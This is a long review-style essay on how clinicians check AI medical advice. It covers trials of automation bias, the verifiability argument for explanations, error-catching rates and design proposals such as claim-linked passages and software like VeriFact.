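The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students, with a control group that saw no explanations. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones didn't significantly raise it. Beginners have little knowledge to test an explanation against, so these results are probably close to the worst case.

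### With the evidence on the screen

Chanda and colleagues came much closer to testing a verification interface. In their experiment, 46 physicians rated the AI's cited passages before answering. The researchers told the physicians not to consult colleagues, textbooks or anything else, so they had only the passages and their own knowledge.

Nobody planted errors in this study. The AI, built on a model called Llama-4 Scout, made its own, and the invitation didn't warn physicians about them. The published counts make it possible to work out how the physicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

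| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The AI's errors lowered physicians' accuracy even when they read the cited passages. In 17 of the 48 cases where only the physician was right at first, she gave up her correct answer. In the other 44 cases where the AI was wrong, the physician had also started out wrong, and none ended up right. It's understandable that the passages didn't correct these errors, because the software had retrieved them to answer the question and the AI had then picked which ones to use. A doctor who searches for herself might find a source that supports a different answer.

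The physicians kept 65% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. In the Pakistani trial, the estimated 62% on flawed cases is about two-thirds of the control group's 90.5%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since that control group received good advice and the tasks differed. But these numbers give no sign that cited passages made physicians much better at resisting wrong advice.

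The compulsory ratings and highlighted sentences probably made checking look more effective than it would be on a ward, where a busy doctor can ignore the passages. But the pace made checking harder. The 16 questions were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes in total, leaving under two minutes to read each question, answer it, judge up to five passages and answer again.

Physicians also often disagreed about whether a particular passage supported the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues describe agreement as low to moderate on individual citations, but better on whether an answer had any support at all. So competent doctors can check a claim against the same source and reach different conclusions.

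Chanda and colleagues propose a further experiment to find out whether showing passages helps or hurts overall. It would pair right and wrong recommendations with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages. A well-designed interface should perform well in that test when the evidence contradicts the advice. Their own study provides little information about that situation because it recorded only whether physicians found a passage supportive.

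Electrocardiogram machines, an older technology, commonly print a computer's interpretation on the same sheet as the heart tracing. Studies of them give a rough idea of how often clinicians catch errors when the evidence is in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of tracings that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots.

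Catching three errors in four is far better than the 15.8% in the hallucination study. Doctors learn to read heart tracings early and practise often. A tracing is also the patient's own data, whereas a doctor checking a guideline passage has to decide whether it applies to the patient. Even so, the quarter of errors that doctors missed harmed patients, although checking a tracing takes seconds.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to notice

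Errors were much more common in most of these experiments than in current models' answers. Half of the abstracts the German physicians read were false, and half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan contained an error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found major factual errors in 2.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about respiratory problems, 5.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, and 7.3% of Grok 4.1's.

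If 2.7% of answers contain a major error, a doctor who reads ten answers a day would meet one about every four days. If she noticed 15.8% of them, as the junior clinicians did, she would spot one in about 240 answers, or one about every five weeks if she works five days a week. She would conclude from experience that the AI is wrong about 0.4% of the time, when the real figure is more than six times higher. Because she counts each error she misses as a correct answer, her trust grows faster than it should and she sees less and less reason to check.

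A mammography experiment shows how strongly people can follow an AI they have come to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

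| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right less than half of the time, though they had the mammogram in front of them. The experiment didn't include a version in which the errors started immediately, so it can't show how much of this was due to the ten correct suggestions that came first. It is plausible that people miss more errors when errors are rarer, but the experiment didn't test this.

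Seeing patients' outcomes doesn't necessarily correct misplaced trust either, as the experiments with an imaginary drug showed. Digital Health Insights reports that the doctors' results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study, so medical training seems to have given the doctors no advantage. Viñas, one of the researchers, attributes this partly to causal illusion, the mistaken belief that one event caused another. When a patient recovers after treatment, the advice seems correct, even if she would have recovered anyway.

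The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise when doctors check. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97% when they prompted it to reason step by step. Physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge.

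Suppose an AI attributes a patient's kidney injury to a new antibiotic. A doctor who checked would find that the patient has a kidney injury, that she took the antibiotic, and that the antibiotic can damage kidneys. But the injury began two days before the first dose, which the doctor would notice only by comparing the dates. Invented drugs and tenfold overdoses are much easier to catch, and better models should make those kinds of error less often.

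*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 142 trainee general practitioners, makes a related distinction between types of hallucination. Some wrong answers come with explanations that contradict the facts, which a reader can look up and refute. Others come with correct explanations, like the one about the antibiotic, and checking these would make the wrong answer seem more reliable.

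Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% said they had encountered a medical hallucination. This figure doesn't show how reliably clinicians spot hallucinations, because they could report only the ones they noticed. A doctor who has used a chatbot for a year could easily have noticed several and missed many more.

A more accurate AI can still be safer for patients, even if doctors catch fewer of its errors. If an older model is wrong 20% of the time and doctors catch half of its errors, 10% of its answers are undetected errors. A newer model that is wrong 2.7% of the time leaves fewer undetected errors even if doctors catch none. But doctors may contribute very little to the newer model's safety, while the rules still treat them as its main safeguard.

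Finding each error also takes more work as errors become rarer. With one major error in every 37 answers and about seven claims in each answer, a doctor would have to check around 260 claims to find it. If each claim took two minutes to trace by hand, the search would take almost nine hours, and few doctors would keep that up. If the right passage were beside each claim and took ten seconds to read, the search would take about 45 minutes.

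## Why explanations add little and checking can add more

Clinicians sometimes trust an AI more when it explains its advice, but the explanations rarely help them tell good advice from bad. One likely cause is that most explanations don't give clinicians a way to check the answer. The main experiments on clinicians fit this idea, although they differ in too many ways to prove it.

| Task and participants | Added to the advice | Main outcome | Results split by right and wrong advice? | Result |
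|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, primary care physicians | Written reasons | Accuracy | Yes | No sign of a gain over the bare diagnosis |
| Chest X-rays, students and non-specialist doctors | Written reasons | Accuracy | Yes | No overall gain; worse than heatmaps when the AI was wrong |
| Blood orders, surgeons and physicians | Chart and clinical note | Trust and weight of advice | No | Both rose |
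| Melanoma, dermatologists | Named features outlined on the image | Accuracy | No | Small gain |
| Mammograms, six breast radiologists | Heatmap | Acceptance of wrong advice | Yes | Roughly halved |
| Skin disease questions, physicians | Cited passages to judge | Accuracy and reliance | Yes | Good resistance to errors only when no passage seemed supportive |
| Cancer treatment, clinicians | Single claims linked to guidelines | Trust | Not in the abstract | Large rise |

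The blood-ordering experiment and the cancer trial by Adams and colleagues found large rises in trust, but neither shows what happened when the advice was wrong. Over-reliance fell most clearly among specialists who could compare the AI's evidence with an image they knew how to read. None of these experiments gave one group a written explanation and another a claim-by-claim display of the same advice, and counted the errors each group accepted. The case for checking therefore also depends on a theoretical argument and on experiments with people who weren't clinicians.

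### The verifiability argument

The theoretical argument comes from two computer scientists, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*. It has three premises:

1. An explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps her verify the AI's answer.
2. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't verify it.
3. For many tasks, no explanation would make the answer easy to verify.

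If all three are true, most explanations won't improve decisions, however clear or honest they are.

A maze illustrates the first premise. Suppose an AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the AI's good answers and spend her effort on the mazes it got wrong. Together, she and the AI can do better than either would alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance. Sudoku is similar, since filling in a grid is much harder than checking a finished one.

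Most explanations don't work like the drawn path. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader who checks only the highlights will miss this and agree with the AI. The explanation for adenosine had the same fault because it left out the patient's asthma.

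An AI can also give a bad explanation for a correct answer. A doctor who notices the bad reasoning may reject the answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to work out the case from scratch, so the AI has saved her no time.

To support the second premise, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation also achieved it.

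This pattern is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and borderline cases are easy to classify in whichever way fits the argument. Only one of the 29 results, on treating sepsis, concerns a clinical decision. The argument is also about accuracy rather than trust, so it doesn't conflict with the blood-ordering experiment, in which an explanation raised trust and changed orders without necessarily making them better.

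Two of the three exceptions come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an early and unusually careful test. In it, 1,626 people recruited online judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. In many earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person.

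On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. For the logic questions, the explanations were short written arguments, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either. In both tasks, explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

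Even highlights chosen by a human expert led to about the same accuracy on the reviews as the AI's highlights. But on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert's highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

Book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to see. This fits the first premise, since an explanation can expose an error only to someone who can recognise it. The same reason may explain why outlined features helped dermatologists, who know what each feature should look like.

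### Verifying that a treatment is best

The third premise matters most in medicine, because some clinical answers are much easier to verify than others. A doctor can look up the maximum dose of a drug, but not whether a particular patient will survive the month, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

Many treatment questions fall between these extremes, and another maze from Fok and Weld shows why. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. Drawing the path to its chosen exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation wouldn't help, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

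The claim "verapamil is better" compares treatments. A guideline passage that supports verapamil for this heart rhythm shows that it is a reasonable drug. To verify that it is the best choice for this patient, the doctor also needs to see the evidence on adenosine and asthma, and perhaps on other drugs. If a display shows support only for the recommended treatment, the doctor may find every claim supported and still not know whether another treatment would be better.

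A failed check can be just as inconclusive. A maze may have a solution even if the path someone drew crosses a wall, and in the same way a claim may be true even if the citation given for it doesn't support it. Physicians in the citation study by Chanda and colleagues often took a failed citation as proof that the claim was false, and so turned down good advice.

### What a convincing explanation is worth

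A doctor may learn little from an explanation that she finds convincing. Suppose that an AI's advice is right 80% of the time, and that she finds its explanation convincing in 95% of cases when the advice is right and 85% when it is wrong. Out of 100 recommendations, she is convinced by 76 right ones and 17 wrong ones. Advice with a convincing explanation is therefore right in 76 of 93 cases, or about 82%, compared with 80% for all advice.

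Now suppose she checks each answer against a source, and 95% of right answers pass but only 20% of wrong ones do. Then 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right 95% of the time. Only 4 of the 20 that fail are right, so her confidence in an answer that fails should drop to 20%.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, where 80% is 4 to 1:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass)

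This gives 4 × 95/85, or about 4.5 to 1, for the explanation and 4 × 95/20, or 19 to 1, for the check. Only the ratio of the two percentages changes the odds. If better writing made the explanations convincing for 99% of right answers and 97% of wrong ones, the doctor would find more of the advice persuasive but learn even less from each convincing explanation.

Real checks are less selective than the invented one. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that most raters found a supportive passage for about 85% of the AI's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. The last row of the table applies those rates to an AI that is right 80% of the time.

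| What the doctor goes by | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance of being right after passing | Chance of being right after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation (invented) | 95% | 85% | 82% | 57% |
| Good check (invented) | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Supportive passage (rates from Chanda and colleagues) | 85% | 46% | 88% | 52% |

Passages like these would be more informative than the invented explanation but much less informative than the invented check. The 46% is a rough estimate because the AI gave only about 24 wrong answers to the questions used to calculate it. It also comes from majority votes among three physicians, and a single doctor might judge the passages less well.

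In the example, the doctor still follows four wrong recommendations even with the good check. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, she over-relied four times. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes, because nobody can know at the time which cases will turn out badly. They would call her reliance appropriate if she followed the AI whenever it was more likely than she was to be right. That is a fairer way to judge the doctor, but judging the display still requires counting the errors she accepted, since each one affects a patient.

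The starting figure of 80% has to come from testing the AI on patients, and some writers think such testing makes explanations unnecessary. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. Opponents of mandatory explanations point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. Supporters reply that an AI's test results carry over to new hospitals less reliably than a drug's. In one of their examples, a model that had outperformed eye specialists during training couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor.

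A doctor can use the AI's validation results on similar patients to judge how much to trust it before she reads its answer, then check the answer to judge whether it deserves more or less trust than usual.

### When a check is worth the time

A doctor won't check every answer, nor should she. Checking pays when:

probability of an error × chance of catching it × harm avoided > effort of checking

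Suppose that 5% of answers contain an error, that a check would catch 80% of them, and that a doctor would give up 120 minutes to avoid the harm from an error. Checking an answer is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes of her time. If an answer contains seven claims and each takes two minutes to trace, checking them all takes 14 minutes and isn't worth it. If the right passage is beside each claim and takes ten seconds to read, checking them all takes about 70 seconds and is worth it.

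The 80% catch rate is optimistic. Oncology specialists found 47.8% of the errors planted in discharge summaries, according to Targeted Oncology, and at that rate the check would be worthwhile only if it took less than 2.9 minutes. For the junior clinicians, who noticed 15.8% of hallucinations, the limit would be under a minute, so even the 70-second check would take too long. An interface therefore has to make errors easier to recognise as well as quicker to check.

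An error can do far more harm than the loss of 120 minutes of a doctor's time, and if it could kill a patient, almost any check is worthwhile. But the doctor must make the effort now, for every answer, while the harm is rare and falls on the patient.

She may also underestimate the probability of an error. A doctor who notices few of the AI's mistakes might think 0.4% of its answers are seriously wrong when the true figure is 2.7%. With the other numbers unchanged, she would think a check was worth 23 seconds when it is worth about two and a half minutes.

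Some checks take more effort than the AI saves. In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024) report that one doctor found it more effort to check GPT-4's responses than to make a diagnosis without it. That is one person's experience with an old model, but anyone in that position has good reason to stop using the AI or to stop checking it.

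In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Across five studies, 731 members of the public tried to find which of four exits from a maze was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes came in three sizes. The AI explained its answer by giving a path to the exit it chose, which some participants saw highlighted on the maze and others read as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right".

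The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were slow to solve alone, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. People who read written directions for the same kind of path accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. In both medium and large mazes, over-reliance was lower with the highlighted path than with the directions.

This is the most direct evidence that checking effort matters, because the researchers changed how easily people could check the path without changing the information it gave them. Rewards also mattered, as people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants in that group accepted a wrong answer.

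Errors are often harder to see in medicine than they were in these experiments. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who looked could see the error. Wrong medical advice often comes with statements that are true, relevant or only slightly overstated. The written directions in the experiments were also unusually tedious, while a short clinical note is much easier to follow. The experiments show that making checking easier can reduce over-reliance when the evidence exposes the error, but they don't show how often guideline passages would expose it.

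### Other reasons why explanations might add little

**Clinicians may already trust the AI**, in which case an explanation can't raise their trust much. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers once had to persuade clinicians that their tools worked, but many people now assume that AI is superior and treat the human reviewer as someone who signs off its work. That could explain some weak results, including any from the hospital where senior doctors adopted AI consultation advice as readily as specialists' advice.

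High starting trust doesn't explain the other results. In the ultrasound and breast scan experiments, average trust without explanations was around 3 out of 5, so it had plenty of room to rise, but it didn't. High starting trust also can't account for how rarely explanations help people reject wrong advice, since people who trust an AI too much have the most to gain from a warning.

**The explanation may not reflect the model's reasoning.** Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Many explanations aren't faithful, including the reasons GPT-4V wrote for the skin classifier's diagnoses.

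In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness in 56% of the papers, but only 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate because the model's classifications matched those of Moshkovitz and colleagues in 88% of the 25 judgements they checked by hand. They regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases but not sufficient.

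For a single decision, an explanation may not need to be faithful to how the answer was reached. Fok and Weld point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification later. That justification is unfaithful, but it can still prove the answer right. A complete list of the numerical weights in a large model is perfectly faithful, but it is no use to a doctor with a patient waiting.

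In the University of Michigan experiment on respiratory failure, biased models misled clinicians even though heatmaps showed the models' mistakes. Lack and colleagues also argue that a language model's explanation of a wrong answer, even if faithful, doesn't necessarily lead people to reject that answer.

An explanation's faithfulness to the model matters more to people who build and audit models, because they need to know what a model has learned before clinicians use it on many more patients. A doctor deciding on one treatment mainly needs to know whether the advice is right.

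**Fluent reasoning may invite deference.** Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, and chatbots often show users these steps or a summary. Lack and colleagues argue that this text looks like the reasoning of a competent person, which makes the AI seem like a candidate for deference. In their view, people defer when they also believe that the AI knows more than they do, since nobody defers to every human who can reason. As an extreme case, they cite a study in which explanations contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

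Lack and colleagues make an argument without running a new experiment, and existing results give it mixed support. Written reasons made lay people follow a skin classifier more closely, and text explanations made readers of chest X-rays more likely to accept some kinds of wrong advice. But there was no sign that written reasons made the primary care physicians more willing to accept the skin classifier's diagnoses. In the maze experiments, written directions didn't increase over-reliance compared with the answer alone, but they hardly resembled an expert's reasoning, so they are a poor test of the effect of fluency.

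Explanations can fail to help both because they are fluent and because they offer nothing to check. Fluency can explain why some explanations do harm. In the invented example, it is one reason the doctor finds 85% of wrong answers convincing. Even harmless explanations do little good because they give the doctor nothing to check.

### Claims that a check can't settle

Some medical claims are neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted, even if a doctor has unlimited time to check them. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check 20 health claims from Reddit. For each claim, software retrieved summaries of ten randomised trials. The experts judged whether each trial was relevant, then gave an overall verdict on the claim and explained their verdict.

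The final round produced 25 verdicts on five claims, and 20 of those verdicts were that none of the trials was relevant. One claim was that grapefruit might change how two epilepsy drugs work. No trial had tested this, and such a trial may not be feasible. Other claims are impossible to test because the experiment would be unethical or because its result would be too little use for anyone to fund it.

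Agreement among the experts was also poor. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 for their overall verdicts and 0.16 for whether a trial was relevant. The 0.12 overstates the disagreement, because all five experts gave the same verdict on three of the five claims. Agreeing on a verdict that nearly everyone uses does little to raise the score.

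AI advice to doctors should be easier to check than Reddit posts, because it is usually more precise and because guidelines cover many questions that no trial has tested directly. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to how often clinical advice would be uncheckable, but the sources of disagreement that Joseph and colleagues describe can occur in clinical advice too.

Some claims were too vague to check. One person had read that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts couldn't agree whether this meant milder symptoms or skipped periods. Advice to "consider a lower dose in frail patients" is similarly vague because it doesn't define frailty or give the dose. A guideline passage that uses the same vague words would appear to fully support this advice.

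A claim can also depend on a mistaken premise. The person asking about herbs wanted a more regular cycle because her ADHD medication seemed to stop working near the end of it. The experts considered that premise wrong but disagreed about whether it should affect their verdict on the herbs. Fact-checking software that treats the doctor's question as evidence would not correct such a mistake.

Sometimes the evidence is mixed. Suppose one guideline recommends a drug for patients over 75 and another advises against it. A display that searches for the passage closest to the AI's claim may show only the guideline that supports it. The claim then passes the check, and the doctor doesn't learn that the guidelines disagree.

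Finally, experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about how wrong a claim is. One claim was that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems. An expert might call this a small exaggeration, because the juice may help slowly, or a serious falsehood, because it could lead someone to delay effective treatment. Doctors could disagree in the same way about whether "strictly contraindicated" counts as an error in the adenosine case.

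Written reasons are more useful for claims like these. Joseph and colleagues found that experts who chose different labels often gave similar reasons and often accepted one another's explanations as valid. A doctor weighing a disputed treatment may therefore learn more from a short account of why experts disagree than from a mark showing that the claim passed.

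## What this means for the design of clinical decision support

Software can't settle a medical question that the evidence leaves open, but it can make the other claims in an answer quick to check and show the doctor which ones she can't check. Several design choices would help it do both, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Design choice | Best evidence so far | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
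| Exact passage beside each claim | Easier checking reduced over-reliance in mazes; claim-by-claim display raised oncology clinicians' trust | Lay study for catching errors, clinician trial for trust |
| Marking unsupported claims | Physicians resisted wrong advice when no passage seemed supportive, but also rejected good advice | Clinician experiment with no comparison display |
| Marking missing patient facts | One clinician preferred explanations that did this | Mostly argument |
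| Short explanations, with more on request | Accuracy fell when breast scan displays added more detail | Weak clinician evidence for brevity, argument for "on request" |
| Clinician's own judgement first | No clear benefit in the skin experiment | Mostly argument |
| Directing effort to claims that would change treatment | None that tests it directly | Argument |
| The AI's record on similar cases | A small gain when people guessed incomes | Lay study |

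### Passages for and against

A passage quoted beside a claim has to be long enough to include any conditions on the recommendation, and the display has to show when the passage supports only part of the claim. In the aspirin example, the quotation didn't cover the instruction to start at 12 weeks. If the software highlighted every part of the claim that the passage supports, "12 weeks" would be left unhighlighted, and a hurried doctor would be more likely to notice the missing support.

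The software should also search for evidence against the recommendation and for evidence on the main alternative. If an AI recommends adenosine for a woman with asthma, a search for supporting passages will find that adenosine treats her arrhythmia. Only a search for reasons to avoid the drug will find the warning about asthma.

In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Yang and colleagues observed that clinicians often check one another's suggestions against published research. So instead of explaining how the model worked, their prototype showed literature that bore on whether the AI's suggestion was sound and whether it applied to the patient. Clinicians from three disease areas tried it, and the researchers considered the approach promising. But this was an early design study, so it can't establish whether the literature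 helped clinicians reject wrong suggestions.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports a compatible result from clinicians who used an AI that predicts treatment effects. Those who found it most useful in practice treated its output as evidence to weigh alongside their own assessment.

### Marking what is missing

When physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues found no supporting passage, they often rejected good advice as well as bad. A display should therefore use different labels for "no source found" and "the source disagrees", and a physician who sees "no source found" should know that the claim may still be true.

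Decision support needs to mark missing patient facts separately, because a list of the AI's claims doesn't show what the AI left out. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a program that does this for a related task, deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. For each entry requirement, it records whether the patient's notes contain the answer, a written rule supplied a default, or the answer is unknown. It also lists the conditions that would reverse its decision.

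A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems, using 16 patient–trial pairs for each. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 cases against the first system, with three ties, and in 11 against the second, with two ties. One person's preference is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that the markings expose errors. A better reason to mark missing facts is how often they lead to disagreements with the reference answer. In one test, 31 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements came from how it filled in missing patient information, and only ten came from misreading the text.

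For treatment advice, the software could take the warnings on the recommended drug's label and look for each one in the patient's notes. For the adenosine answer, the result might look like this:

| Fact that could rule out adenosine | Patient's notes | Mentioned in the AI's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Poorly controlled | No |
| Heart block | No information | No |
| Hypersensitivity to adenosine | No information | No |

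The asthma now has a row, although the AI never mentioned it. A doctor who sees "No information" knows to ask the patient or look at the heart tracing, whereas a blank space might suggest that someone had already ruled the problem out. Some drug labels list dozens of warnings, though, and doctors will stop reading if most of the rows never matter.

### Short explanations, and the doctor's own answer

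*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, the breast scan experiment, provides only weak evidence for keeping explanations short. Accuracy fell at the most detailed levels of explanation, but all participants saw the levels in the same order, so the order may have caused the drop.

A short explanation can include the fact that the advice depends on, as in "Verapamil rather than adenosine because of her asthma". The doctor can check that against the patient's notes and the drug label. Three more sentences about how the rhythm arises would take longer to read without giving the doctor anything else to check.

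Putting the rest behind a button fits the suggestion by Haas and colleagues to present explanations in layers. But the doctors who most need the detail may not open it, because they don't know they are missing anything. For disputed treatments, the software should probably describe the disagreement straight away, since a doctor who doesn't know about it can't take it into account.

Asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice may not prevent automation bias. It made no clear difference to accuracy in the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, and radiologists in the mammography study who decided first still changed some of their correct answers to wrong ones.

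Asking doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's could also make under-reliance worse. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues answered first and rarely switched, even when the AI was right. Committing to an answer may have made them less willing to change it, although the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Asking first is therefore most defensible for decisions where doctors are usually right without help and a wrong AI recommendation could do serious harm.

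Recording a doctor's answer before showing the AI's advice is also useful when it doesn't change the doctor's mind. The hospital can use these records to find out how often doctors abandoned a correct decision after seeing the AI's advice, which it can't learn from acceptance rates.

### Claims that would change the treatment

Junior clinicians were no better at catching hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher, so an interface shouldn't leave them to pick out the important claims. If a doctor has one minute to check an answer with seven claims and divides her time evenly, she has less than nine seconds for each. If the software puts the two claims that would change the treatment at the top, she can spend 30 seconds on each of those.

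Asking a language model which of its reasons mattered is an unreliable way to choose those claims. VERDICT tested language models on cases in which they had judged a patient ineligible for a trial. The patient's record was edited so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and the models were run again. They changed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician judged about 80% of the edited records valid, so faulty edits explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

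The same test suggests a better method, in which the software changes one fact at a time and reruns the advice to see whether the recommendation changes. If removing the asthma changes the answer from verapamil to adenosine, the asthma belongs at the top of the list. VERDICT goes further by leaving the final decision to a logic solver, a program that applies formal rules exactly. The conditions VERDICT lists are certain to affect the decision, provided the language model translated the notes and the trial's requirements correctly. Treatment choices are harder to write as formal rules than trial entry requirements are, so rerunning the advice is more realistic for most decision support.

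Ranking claims can also lead a doctor to miss errors. She will look less closely at the claims near the bottom, and the software may have wrongly placed an incorrect claim there.

### How the AI performed on similar patients

A doctor can also use how often the AI has been wrong to decide how carefully to check its answers. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) argues that the useful figure is the AI's record on cases similar to the current one. It draws on an experiment in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in five different ways. Giving them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but giving them its performance on similar past cases did.

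The article makes recommendations for physicians, but its participants were almost certainly not physicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, with the same number of participants, the same number of groups (five) and most of the same researchers. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants saw a few details about each of 40 Californians, such as age, education and type of employer, and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000. The AI was right for 32 of the 40.

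| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, and the gain was less than two answers in 40. Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without AI separately, so those comparisons weren't fully randomised. The 2.5-point difference between the similar-people group and the group that saw only the prediction could be due to chance. An ordinary confidence score did at least as well and is easier to provide.

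Behzad and colleagues' results don't support the claim in Wang's abstract that the record on similar cases is especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. They chose four of the AI's eight wrong predictions so that its accuracy on similar people was misleadingly high. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw this accuracy had nearly twice the odds of following the AI on those four, and roughly half the odds on wrong predictions where the accuracy was suitably low. The accuracy on similar people misled participants slightly less than the confidence score did, but that difference could be due to chance.

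Participants also found out after every guess whether they had been right, which let them learn how far to trust the numbers. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback. A hospital would also have to find enough similar patients. If the AI was right for 14 of 20, its observed accuracy is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The display should show the number of patients as well as the percentage.

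### Software that checks the claims

Checking by hand is slow, even for people paid to do it. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours comparing 13,290 statements with patients' records. Three clinicians labelled each statement, so each label took nearly two and a half minutes on average. This is why several groups have built software to do the checking.

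VeriFact checks text about a particular patient, such as a summary of a hospital stay. It splits the text into statements, retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's record for each one, and has a language model label the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient needed a breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, staff had put the tube in for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the statement as not supported. A reader could easily have missed the error because the patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

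On AI-written summaries for 100 patients, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. High agreement is easy to reach when most statements are supported. If 90% are supported, a program that approves every statement will be right 90% of the time.

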